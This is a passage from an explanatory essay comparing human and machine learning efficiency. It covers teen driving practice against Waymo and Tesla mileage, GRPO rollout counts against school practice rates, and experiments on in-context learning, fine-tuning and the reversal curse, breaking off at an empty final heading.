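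Patel's other reply, about marginal data, doesn't depend on the size of the genome. He thinks that even a pretrained model needs far more data than an educated adult to learn one more skill. This is the better argument, but it assumes that pretraining gives a model the same kind of head start as an adult's education. Predicting text may teach a model a great deal about programming and much less about which things on an unfamiliar screen are worth walking towards. Dubey's players became about eleven times slower when they lost clues of that kind, though their ability to learn hadn't changed. A pretrained model that needs a lot of data for a new skill may have a poor learning method, or it may lack the right assumptions for that skill.

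## Learning to drive

Driving is the most common example in arguments about marginal data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 or so years of earlier physical experience as training, he estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Waymo runs driverless taxis, while Tesla sells cars with an assistance system that the owner must supervise and also runs a smaller taxi service. LeCun's earlier *Learning From Observation* compares the same 20 hours with hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate drivers and millions for programs that learn by trial and error.

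### How well people drive after 20 hours

Many American teenagers have to practise for longer than that. Virginia requires 45 hours with a supervising adult, according to the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025). The report uses recordings from cameras in Virginia teenagers' cars. Learners in the less practised group averaged 17 hours, and the more practised group 52.7.

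In Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025), teenagers with roughly Patel's 20 hours of practice had 17 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving, while those with roughly 50 hours of practice had 12. A near-crash is a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid hitting something. Practice may not explain the whole difference, since families that practise more could also be more careful.

New drivers learn to handle the car in four to six hours, a researcher on an earlier study told Education Week (2018). By their last three months with a learner's permit, the teenagers in that study were as safe as the adults. After they got their licences, their crashes and near misses rose sharply. The Day's *Study* reports that their rate stayed about the same for the rest of the first year, and other research finds that new drivers remain at higher risk for a year or two. In *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers'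 Crash Risk*, 82 teenagers drove an average of 1,259 miles as learners and had a total of 49 crashes in their first year of driving alone.

New drivers can't have forgotten how to drive in the week they got their licences, so the adult in the passenger seat had presumably been keeping them safe by spotting hazards, choosing easier routes and discouraging speeding. A few dozen hours of practice are therefore enough to drive safely with an experienced adult in the car, but not to drive as safely as that adult when alone.

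### Miles driven and miles trained on

Companies publish how far their cars have driven much more often than how much driving they used for training. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but doesn't make clear whether that is a total or a weekly figure. Sina Auto reported that Tesla's customers had driven 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with its assistance system by November 2026.

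Self-driving companies don't necessarily train their models on every mile their cars drive. Most driving is uneventful, and Waymo uses an automated critic to find the poor driving that is worth learning from. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Given five seconds of road layout, traffic lights and movements, the models predicted where everyone would go in the next 11 seconds.

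Waymo's taxis have learned from more data than this figure includes. It leaves out the data used to train other networks to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes further training on data from driverless miles and in simulation.

| What is counted | Miles | Divided by a learner's 1,259 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the Waymo study | 5.6 million | 4,400 |
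| Waymo's driverless miles | 270 million | 210,000 |
| Waymo's simulated miles | at least 10 billion | at least 8 million |
| Tesla's miles with a supervising owner | 17 billion | 14 million |

Only the 5.6 million miles are known to be training data in full.

### The ratio worked out three ways

Counting only practice, 447,000 hours is about 22,000 times Patel's 20 hours and 10,000 times Virginia's 45.

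If the learner's earlier life also counts, 16 years at 16 waking hours a day adds up to about 93,000 hours, and the ratio falls to about 5. Patel's estimate of at least three to four orders of magnitude would then require 93 million to 930 million hours of machine experience. Tesla's 17 billion miles equal about 570 million hours at 30 miles an hour, so his estimate holds if every mile that customers drove with the system counts as training data. Waymo's driverless miles, at the 12.5 miles an hour of its training set, give a ratio of about 230.

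A ratio of 5 is probably too low, though, because it counts the teenager's childhood but not the machine's earlier training. Part of Waymo's system is a vision-language model that the company trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving, so it draws on a huge amount of text and images that nobody knows how to convert into hours.

The fairest method would be to compare the miles each learner needs to reach the same crash rate. Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. If a new driver covers 10,000 miles a year and reaches the average human rate after one or two years, that takes 11,000 to 21,000 miles, including 1,000 as a learner.

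Waymo's published totals don't show when its system reached 3.8. Using all 270 million miles gives a ratio of 13,000 to 25,000, which is almost certainly too high, because the average over those miles was already far below 3.8. Using only the 5.6 million training miles gives 270 to 510, but those miles exclude simulation and everything else the system learned from. The human figure is also rough, because the studies of teenagers count near-crashes and dented bumpers, while Waymo's benchmark counts injuries. The data therefore only place the ratio between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands.

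If competence means matching Waymo's crash rate of 0.7, a fifth of the average for human drivers, the average driver never becomes competent. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with 300 lifetimes of driving, or 900,000 miles each, and most people don't reach that crash rate even with a lifetime of practice. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from paying attention, which is little evidence of how efficiently it learned.

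Tesla's data can't support this calculation. Electrek reports that the company claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles with its assistance system, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla's figure reflects the combined performance of the system and the owner supervising it. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, also argues that the company's comparisons don't stand up to scrutiny.

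Tesla's taxis provide too little evidence so far. Tesla reported a total of 1 million unsupervised miles in September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and average drivers would have only about four injury crashes over that distance. The taxis in Austin had 14 crashes of all kinds in their first 800,000 miles or so, which Electrek estimates is about four times the human rate in similar conditions. The true multiple may be lower, because people don't report many of their minor crashes. By December the total was 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla hasn't said whether this includes supervised driving.

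### Whether the car's computer explains the gap

The LessWrong essay treats a teenager's driving practice as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. Byrnes agrees that this makes it unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data, but he thinks a real difference remains. He argues that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. If one could, he reasons, somebody would already have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

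The essay's response is that a model able to do this would be too big for a car. The steering network has to run on board, and the 16 gigabytes of memory in Tesla's current computer can hold only about 32 billion four-bit weights, even with nothing else stored there. A brain with 150 trillion synapses has almost 5,000 times that number. Smaller models need more data, so the companies may be making up for a small network with a very large number of miles of driving.

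The author puts the chance at 60% that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours that Byrnes's challenge allows. But it is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life, so the program would need less total experience than the teenager. The author also concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. Neither the author nor Byrnes thinks known methods could learn to drive in 30 hours, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty is due to the model's size.

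The size of the model a car can run probably limits how well it drives, but it is a poor explanation for how much data the companies need. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big for the car, then trains small "student" models to imitate them. The car's memory doesn't limit what a teacher can learn from real driving, and a teacher can produce as many examples for its student as the company can pay for. If the small on-board computer were the main reason for needing so many miles, this method should already have removed most of the need. Waymo still insists that nothing can replace real driverless miles, but this is only weak evidence, since a company with 270 million of them has little reason to find out how few would be enough.

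Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect that driving models need more examples to learn the less common situations. Their largest model had 118 million weights and would use less than half a percent of the memory in Tesla's computer, so memory didn't limit its size. However, the model was given the positions of other road users and didn't have to find them in camera images. The best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, in percentage terms, so much larger training runs could reach the limit of the car's computer.

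Increasing model size also doesn't seem to cut the data requirement enough. Even an infinitely large language model would need only 7 to 10 times less data than a compute-optimal one, while going from 447,000 hours to 30 requires a 15,000-fold reduction. Driving may follow a different scaling law, but that law would have to be very different for size to close the gap.

Simulation can replace far more human driving than that, even for a tiny network. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 650,000 weights with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. It practised in a simulator among copies of itself, gaining a point for reaching its destination and losing one for crashing or leaving the road. It was also penalised for straying from the style of the recordings. In tests among recorded traffic, it caused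 a collision in 0.7% of scenes. The rate was 2.1% when the network was trained without the human recordings, and 1.6% for a program trained to imitate 52 days of human driving.

The network needed half an hour of human driving, a fortieth of Patel's 20 hours, but it also practised in the simulator for the equivalent of 63 years, or about 555,000 hours. It still wasn't a competent driver by human standards. It collided in 0.7% of the nine-second scenes, or about once every 21 minutes, although the recorded cars couldn't brake or swerve to avoid it. Byrnes could fairly object that the network spent all 63 years on driving, in a simulator that people had built for the purpose.

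### An experiment to decide between them

A direct test would be to train several models, from the size that fits in a car to the largest that a data centre can run, on the same general experience. This could include text, video, games and many hours of watching traffic as a passenger, which teenagers have also had, but no driving practice. Separate copies of each model would then get 30, 300, 3,000 and 17,500 hours of driving with an instructor. Models too large to fit in a car could drive a test car over a fast radio link or, less convincingly, a simulated one.

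A model could be judged competent if it drives as safely as the Virginia teenagers with about 50 hours of practice, who had 12 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving. Testing each model for a few thousand hours, with a safety driver ready to intervene, would give a rough comparison. Injury crashes are so rare that measuring their rate would take millions of miles.

If the hours needed fell steeply as the models grew, and the largest could match the teenagers after about 30 hours, the essay's claim about size would be right. If every model still needed thousands of hours, and the largest did only slightly better than the one that fits in a car, Byrnes would be right that the learning algorithm is what's missing. The researchers should also train a small model to imitate the largest one. If the small model drove almost as well, the limits of the car's computer could not explain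 why the companies need so much real driving.

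## Attempts per problem in reinforcement learning and in school

School exercises are closer to AI training than driving is, because students and models both attempt problems that have a right answer and then find out whether they got it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model generates "hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task". He is referring to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

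### How GRPO works

GRPO repeats a short cycle, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes from start to finish:

1. The developer picks a batch of problems, and the model makes several complete attempts (rollouts) at each one. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
2. A grader scores every attempt, often with 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores.
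4. The training algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far each update can go.
5. The updated model makes new attempts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a right attempt contains a mistake that didn't affect the answer, training makes that mistake more likely too.

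If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. If the model has a probability p of solving the problem and makes G attempts, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out.

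| Chance of solving the problem on each attempt | Chance that 8 attempts teach nothing | Chance that 64 attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 25% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Training wastes many attempts this way. In a *ThinkPrior* (2026) experiment with 1,200 maths problems, the model had learned nothing from 12% to 24% of groups by the tenth step, depending on how the researchers chose the problems. By step 200, the share was 40% to 48%, presumably in part because the model had begun to solve the easier problems every time. According to *Prompt replay* (2026), returning to problems that the model solves about half the time wastes fewer attempts and speeds up early learning, but too much repetition makes progress level off sooner.

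### How many attempts models make

Most published runs use far fewer than hundreds of attempts per problem at a time. DeepSeek's original run used 64 for each question, from a set of about 144,000 questions. Eight is common in more recent work. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses eight for each of 40,306 maths problems. *RLPE* (2026) also uses eight, to teach a model to write prompts for another model, and makes 12,800 attempts in total for each test it trains for. *Search-E1* (2026) uses five for a model that answers questions by searching, because the attempts in groups of three were too often all correct or all wrong.

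GRPO needs more attempts per problem than some older methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO scores each attempt only by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem, while its predecessor trained a second network to estimate how well the model would do.

Going well beyond eight or sixteen attempts per problem often adds little. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model trained to find things on a computer screen. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 lifted its average score from 63.3% to 63.5%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compares 16 attempts with 64 on seven maths tests. The average score rose from 56.0% to 59.6% for a model with 14 billion weights, but only from 49.3% to 49.4% for one with 8 billion.

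There are exceptions. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with 8 attempts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the whole range.

These numbers are for a single visit to a problem, and a model can visit the same problem many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small maths model on 1,209 problems, using 128 problems per step and making eight attempts at each problem. Its test scores did not improve noticeably after about 1,000 steps. By then it had visited each problem about 106 times and made about 850 attempts at it, and by step 2,000 it had made about 1,700. In the *ThinkPrior* experiment, the model visited each of the 1,200 problems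 only 1.3 times on average in 200 steps.

Patel's "hundreds to thousands" of attempts per problem is therefore too high for a single pass, but about right for the total when a model practises a small set of problems repeatedly. With a large set, the number per problem can be much lower. One pass through 40,306 problems with eight attempts at each takes about 322,000 attempts. Leading AI companies publish little about their own training runs, so Patel could be right about them, but outsiders can't check.

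The trade-off between examples and compute applies here too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares training with 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem. Models learned the most from each different problem with 32 attempts, but fewer attempts worked better when compute was scarce.

### How much a grade can teach

A right-or-wrong grade contains very little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it with the information a model gets from pretraining. He measures both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each token in pretraining gives the model at most about 16 bits, which is the amount needed to store the token, and about 3 bits once the model is good at predicting the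 next token.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets one grade per completed attempt, and that grade provides at most 1 bit of information. Ord estimates that long chains of reasoning take over 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For computer tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

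In the example with two right answers out of eight, each grade provides about 0.81 bits of information, because a wrong answer was more likely than a right one. The eight grades provide 6.5 bits in total. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model generates 80,000 tokens to get about as much information as it would from two tokens of ordinary text.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer can also give more than one bit per attempt by awarding partial marks. The main objection is that the bits from a grade are unusually useful, and Ord accepts that this could greatly weaken the argument. Whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to doing that kind of task, while much of the information in web text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty comment.

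### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model can improve a lot from a few bits of information. They trained their model on one maths problem, using 128 copies of it in each step, and the model made 1,024 attempts per step. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on all 1,209 problems.

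The model was solving the training problem almost every time before the hundredth step, but its scores on other problems kept rising long after that. When it trained on one of the problems, its average score on six maths tests rose by 9.9 points between step 500, when it had made half a million attempts, and step 2,000. Eventually its reasoning about the training problem became a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish, although its answers to new problems stayed readable and accurate.

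To rank the problems, the researchers had first trained a model on the whole set, which took about 512,000 further attempts. But the choice of problem hardly mattered, since almost every one they tried raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points.

One of those problems asks for the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The stored answer is 12.8, but 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. The grader was marking the more accurate answer wrong, but the training still worked.

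Every grade in that run came from comparing an attempt with the same stored number, so the grades together couldn't give the model more information than that number. The model already answered 12.8 about 6.3% of the time, so that information is log₂(1 ÷ 0.063), or about 4 bits. The rule for presenting answers adds a little more.

Four bits can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Wang and colleagues found that much of the improvement, including in the run with 1,209 problems, came from the model learning to present its answers in the required form. Training the model only to produce more varied output, with no grades, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

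This supports the objection to Ord's argument, because a tiny amount of outside information greatly improved the score. The model had already learned mathematics in pretraining, from far more text than any student reads, and the extra training made it use what it knew. The result therefore does not show that a model can learn mathematics from one problem.

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives models deep skills in the areas they train on but little breadth. The single-problem experiments are some evidence against this. A model trained on one maths problem did better on general science questions than one trained on all 1,209 problems, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. However, some of these gains could probably come from models presenting their answers better, and neither result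 shows that a model gained broad new knowledge.

### Learning from old attempts

Developers usually discard attempts after using them for one update. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that they can do this because a language model can make a new attempt just by running again, while a robot has to move and a game has to be played out. Still, making the attempts takes up most of the time in each training step, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse them.

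Old attempts come from an earlier version of the model, and reusing them can make training unstable. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows that if the algorithm deals with this instability, old attempts remain useful for much longer than developers had assumed. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a system that stores attempts and filters out those no longer suitable, so it needs substantially fewer new ones.

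*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept all the attempts from a finished reinforcement learning run. They then trained the model from before the run to predict the text of those attempts in the order they were produced, treating right and wrong attempts alike. It performed as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning, and attempts from the last few steps of the run were often enough to achieve this.

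This suggests that most of the attempts go into finding better ways to answer, and that learning those ways takes far fewer. In a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 attempts each, the last five steps contain about 5,000 attempts, or 0.5% of the total. A model that learns from only those 5,000 is more like a student reading a teacher's solutions. Those attempts should still be counted separately, because producing them required the other 995 steps.

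### What experts supply

Patel similarly describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good data for the model to imitate. He argues that this is why developers also need so much material from human experts. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn from its successes, and without that material it would almost never succeed at many professional tasks.

The formula for wasted groups shows how much a few demonstrations could help. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.08% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If training on experts' examples raises the success rate to 5%, about 34% of groups will contain both successes and failures, over 400 times as many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the main reinforcement learning.

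Experts also write rubrics, the marking criteria for work that has no single right answer. Patel's examples of this paid work include lawyers drafting securities filings, consultants writing market research and specialists turning old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and that the companies supplying the data earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who also estimates the spending to be in the billions.

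Neither of them gives the number of demonstrations or rubrics that a skill requires, so nobody can turn these figures into a ratio. Spending is also a poor measure of need, since a wealthy company may buy more examples than the model requires. Students also depend on experts, who write their textbooks, exercises, hints and worked solutions, but a student can usually get by with one textbook and one teacher.

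### Practice in school

The best evidence on how much practice people need comes from Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners who used educational software for maths, science and languages, from late primary school to university. They divided each course into small skills called knowledge components, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting. After a lesson or reading, but before practice, students answered about 65% of questions on a typical component correctly. Students needed about seven practice opportunities to reach 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery.

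The study describes learning with a straight line:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × practice opportunities so far

Here p is the probability of a right answer. The typical learning rate was about 0.1, so each opportunity raised the odds of a right answer by about a tenth. Students differed far more in where they started than in how fast they improved. Those who started at about 75% needed around 4 opportunities, and those who started at about 55% needed around 13.

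Justin Skycak, a maths tutor, objects that the study starts counting practice too late. A student who understands a lesson immediately will start practising at a high level, and the study attributes this to prior knowledge when it could be due to fast learning. In *Critique of Paper*, he describes a gifted student who got the top mark in a calculus exam after about 400 homework problems, while a class he taught did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. This is only one student, but the comparison suggests that the amount of practice people need can vary tenfold.

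Two replications support the general pattern. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) found a median of 7.22 opportunities for 7,161 students using their company's app. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali studied over 15,000 students on six maths topics and also found that students learned at similar rates. But those rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, above 0.1, and their fitted lines imply that students needed between zero and about eight opportunities to reach 80%.

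The estimates also depend on which answers researchers include. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted Koedinger's model using only each student's first ten answers on each skill. The estimated differences in learning rate between students typically more than doubled, and the average learning rate also changed substantially.

Some skills take much longer. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, Chinese pupils practising individual musical pitches improved from 66% to only 73% over thirty repetitions. Seven is therefore a reasonable figure for a small piece of academic knowledge that a student has just had explained, but not for human learning in general.

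### Attempts per skill

Dividing 850 attempts by 7 would compare different things, because the 850 are attempts at one whole problem, while the 7 are opportunities to practise one skill, usually on different problems. Koedinger's software treats 2 × 8 − 30 as two steps, multiplying and then subtracting, each an opportunity to practise a different skill. During one opportunity, a student can also ask for hints, see the right answer and try again, whereas a model in GRPO training gets a grade only after finishing the whole problem.

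It is fairer to compare how many times each learner must practise a skill to improve by the same amount on unseen problems. Wang's model rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500 after training on 1,209 problems, an increase of 1.6 on Koedinger's log-odds scale. A student who gains 0.1 per practice opportunity would need 16 opportunities for each skill to improve as much.

The number of skills in MATH500 is a guess. Skycak's calculus course had about 300 lessons, and MATH500 covers several school subjects, so this comparison assumes that the test draws on 1,000 skills and that each problem uses five of them. The student would then practise skills 16,000 times in total by working through 3,200 problems once each. The model's figures below are for the first 1,000 steps of training.

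| What is counted | Model | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at whole problems | 1,024,000 | 3,200 | 320 |
| Times practising each skill | 5,120 | 16 | 320 |
| Different problems | 1,209 | 3,200 | 0.4 |

If the test covered only 300 skills, the ratio of attempts would be about 1,070, and with 3,000 skills it would be about 107. Using the learning rates that Simpson and colleagues found would raise the ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 4.8. Excluding the points the model gained just by presenting its answers properly would also raise it. These estimates assume that students improve at the same rate from a low starting level, which Koedinger's data don't really test.

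The model therefore made hundreds, perhaps thousands, of times as many attempts as a student would, even though it needed fewer different problems. The ratio covers only marginal data, so it leaves out the model's pretraining, the student's lessons, and what a model can pick up within a session without training. The developer also pays for the million attempts only once.

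## The same lesson given to people and to language models

The figures for students and for reinforcement learning came from different studies with different problems. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) instead gave people and language models the same eight statements to learn, then tested both on the same forty.

### The Chain Rank Task

The lesson is an invented ranking of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by chess skill. People and language models both know who these figures are, but not how they would compare at chess. During learning, they mark statements as true or false, and each statement compares only neighbours in the ranking. If Lincoln ranks just above Einstein, for example, the statements could be "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", always with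 Lincoln first. With two statements for each of the four neighbouring pairs, there are eight learning items.

The test has 40 statements, which cover all ten pairs in both orders. The learner has already learned eight of them, and another eight reverse those, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". The other 24 compare people who aren't neighbours in the ranking, so the learner has to combine several facts. Einstein ranks above Presley in the "aligned" condition, as most people would expect, and below him in the "unaligned" condition.

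Han and McClelland recruited 72 people online, who went through the eight items 20 times and saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake. The participants did simple sums during breaks in the learning and again before the test. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 passes through the items. Separately, they put the items and their answers into the context five times, without changing the weights.

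| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the learning items | Test score, aligned | Test score, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, in context | 2 | below people | below people |
| People | 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Models, fine-tuned | 35 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

At eight items per repetition, people needed about 80 examples. The models needed 16 when learning in context, about a fifth as many, and 280 when fine-tuned, about three and a half times as many. These ratios are much smaller than the ones for whole lifetimes because they count only the examples used to teach this lesson, not earlier experience or training.

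The ratios also depend on an easy competence criterion. Every fine-tuning run ended with a perfect score on the learning items, slightly better than people's 97%, but the models did much worse than people on the new statements. If the criterion is a person's score on the whole test, the fine-tuned models didn't reach it in 75 repetitions, so no ratio can be calculated.

The fine-tuned models were at chance on reversed statements. A model that had learned "Lincoln is better than Einstein" could only guess whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. The models did better on people further apart in the ranking, and best on those in the top and bottom places. Han and McClelland chose the items so that working through the facts in order would always require a reversal, so the models had probably learned something cruder instead, such as that the person at the top usually wins.

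### People who built a ranking

Nobody told the participants to put the five names in order, but many did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 29 of the 54 people in the final analysis said they had kept a ranking in mind while learning, and 37 said they had used one during the test. These "rankers" scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and got nearly everything right. They took about the same time on every kind of statement, while the others slowed down on reversals and on most comparisons between people who weren't next to each other in the order. The others had apparently memorised separate facts and had to combine them to answer each question.

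The models didn't build such a ranking themselves, and they did worse than people even with all the items in context and room to reason. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking in a single line, it answered almost perfectly. Giving it only the items relevant to each question also brought it to about the level of people. In both cases the researchers had done part of the task, either by sorting the names or by choosing the relevant facts. This suggests that the model could use a good summary of the lesson but didn't write one unprompted.

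### Exclusions, settings and older models

Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants, a quarter, because they scored below 80% on the learning items at the end of the lesson. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how people generalise from what they have learned, but it overstates how well people learn. If those 18 had guessed throughout the test, the human averages would have been about 0.83 and 0.75, only four and two points above the fine-tuned models. The average of ten repetitions probably excludes these participants too.

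The figure of 35 repetitions for fine-tuning is specific to this set-up. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and tried eight combinations of two settings, but didn't vary the learning rate. Other settings might have made fine-tuning considerably faster.

The paper also concludes that prior expectations influence people less than models, but the evidence is weak. Scores in the unaligned condition were 4.6 points lower for people and 5.8 points lower for fine-tuned models. Only the difference for models was statistically significant, but there were far more model runs than human participants.

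All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Current reasoning models would almost certainly sort five names correctly from the items in their context, so that part of the result is probably out of date. It is less clear whether fine-tuning has improved in the same way.

### Reversed statements in later experiments

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The experiments used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model that had learned to produce the description from the name couldn't produce the name from the description.

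Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave these descriptions to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both in context and through fine-tuning. With the whole set in context, the model nearly always chose the right name out of four. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero. Random guessing would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce, so its score exaggerates how little it had learned.

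Fine-tuning did better when the facts were related. Another test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model scored above chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts about a category supported the same answer. In-context learning still did better, but by a smaller margin. A few isolated facts, as in the Chain Rank Task, are therefore close to the worst case for fine-tuning.

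Newer models can make up for some of the weakness by reasoning before they answer. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to search its memory. It then combined two learned facts about as well as a model given all the facts in its context, and the skill carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered.

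Pure reversals remained much harder. To name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through names one by one, recalling and rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. People do something similar when they run through the alphabet to remember a name. The model's search sometimes works with 120 invented celebrities, but the model has to produce the right name before checking it, and its checks are unreliable.

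The failure seems to come from word order. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models do learn that one relation is the inverse of another, and training them on both orders largely removes the failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. But such fixes may not produce a single, flexible memory of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with an objective that fixed the problem and found signs that they stored the two directions of a fact separately.

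A ranking of n people gives 2(n − 1) learning items and 2n(n − 1) test statements, which is n times as many. A model that could judge only the statements it was trained on would need five times as many examples as a perfect reasoner to learn a ranking of five people, and 100 times as many for 100 people. These ratios are upper limits, since the fine-tuned models judged many unseen comparisons correctly.

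A model can write those extra examples, so people don't have to collect them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training set in context and write out what followed from it, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as in-context learning, and sometimes better.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tried something similar with 75 invented news items. One defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and the models had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen models fine-tuned on the news alone did badly. When the models wrote their own questions and answers about the news and trained on those, the larger ones scored nearly as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the news in the prompt. Putting the news in front of each question during training removed nearly all the benefit, probably because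 the model could find the answer there without storing it. Like generated pretraining text, the method needs less data but more compute.

### Tasks where fine-tuning does better

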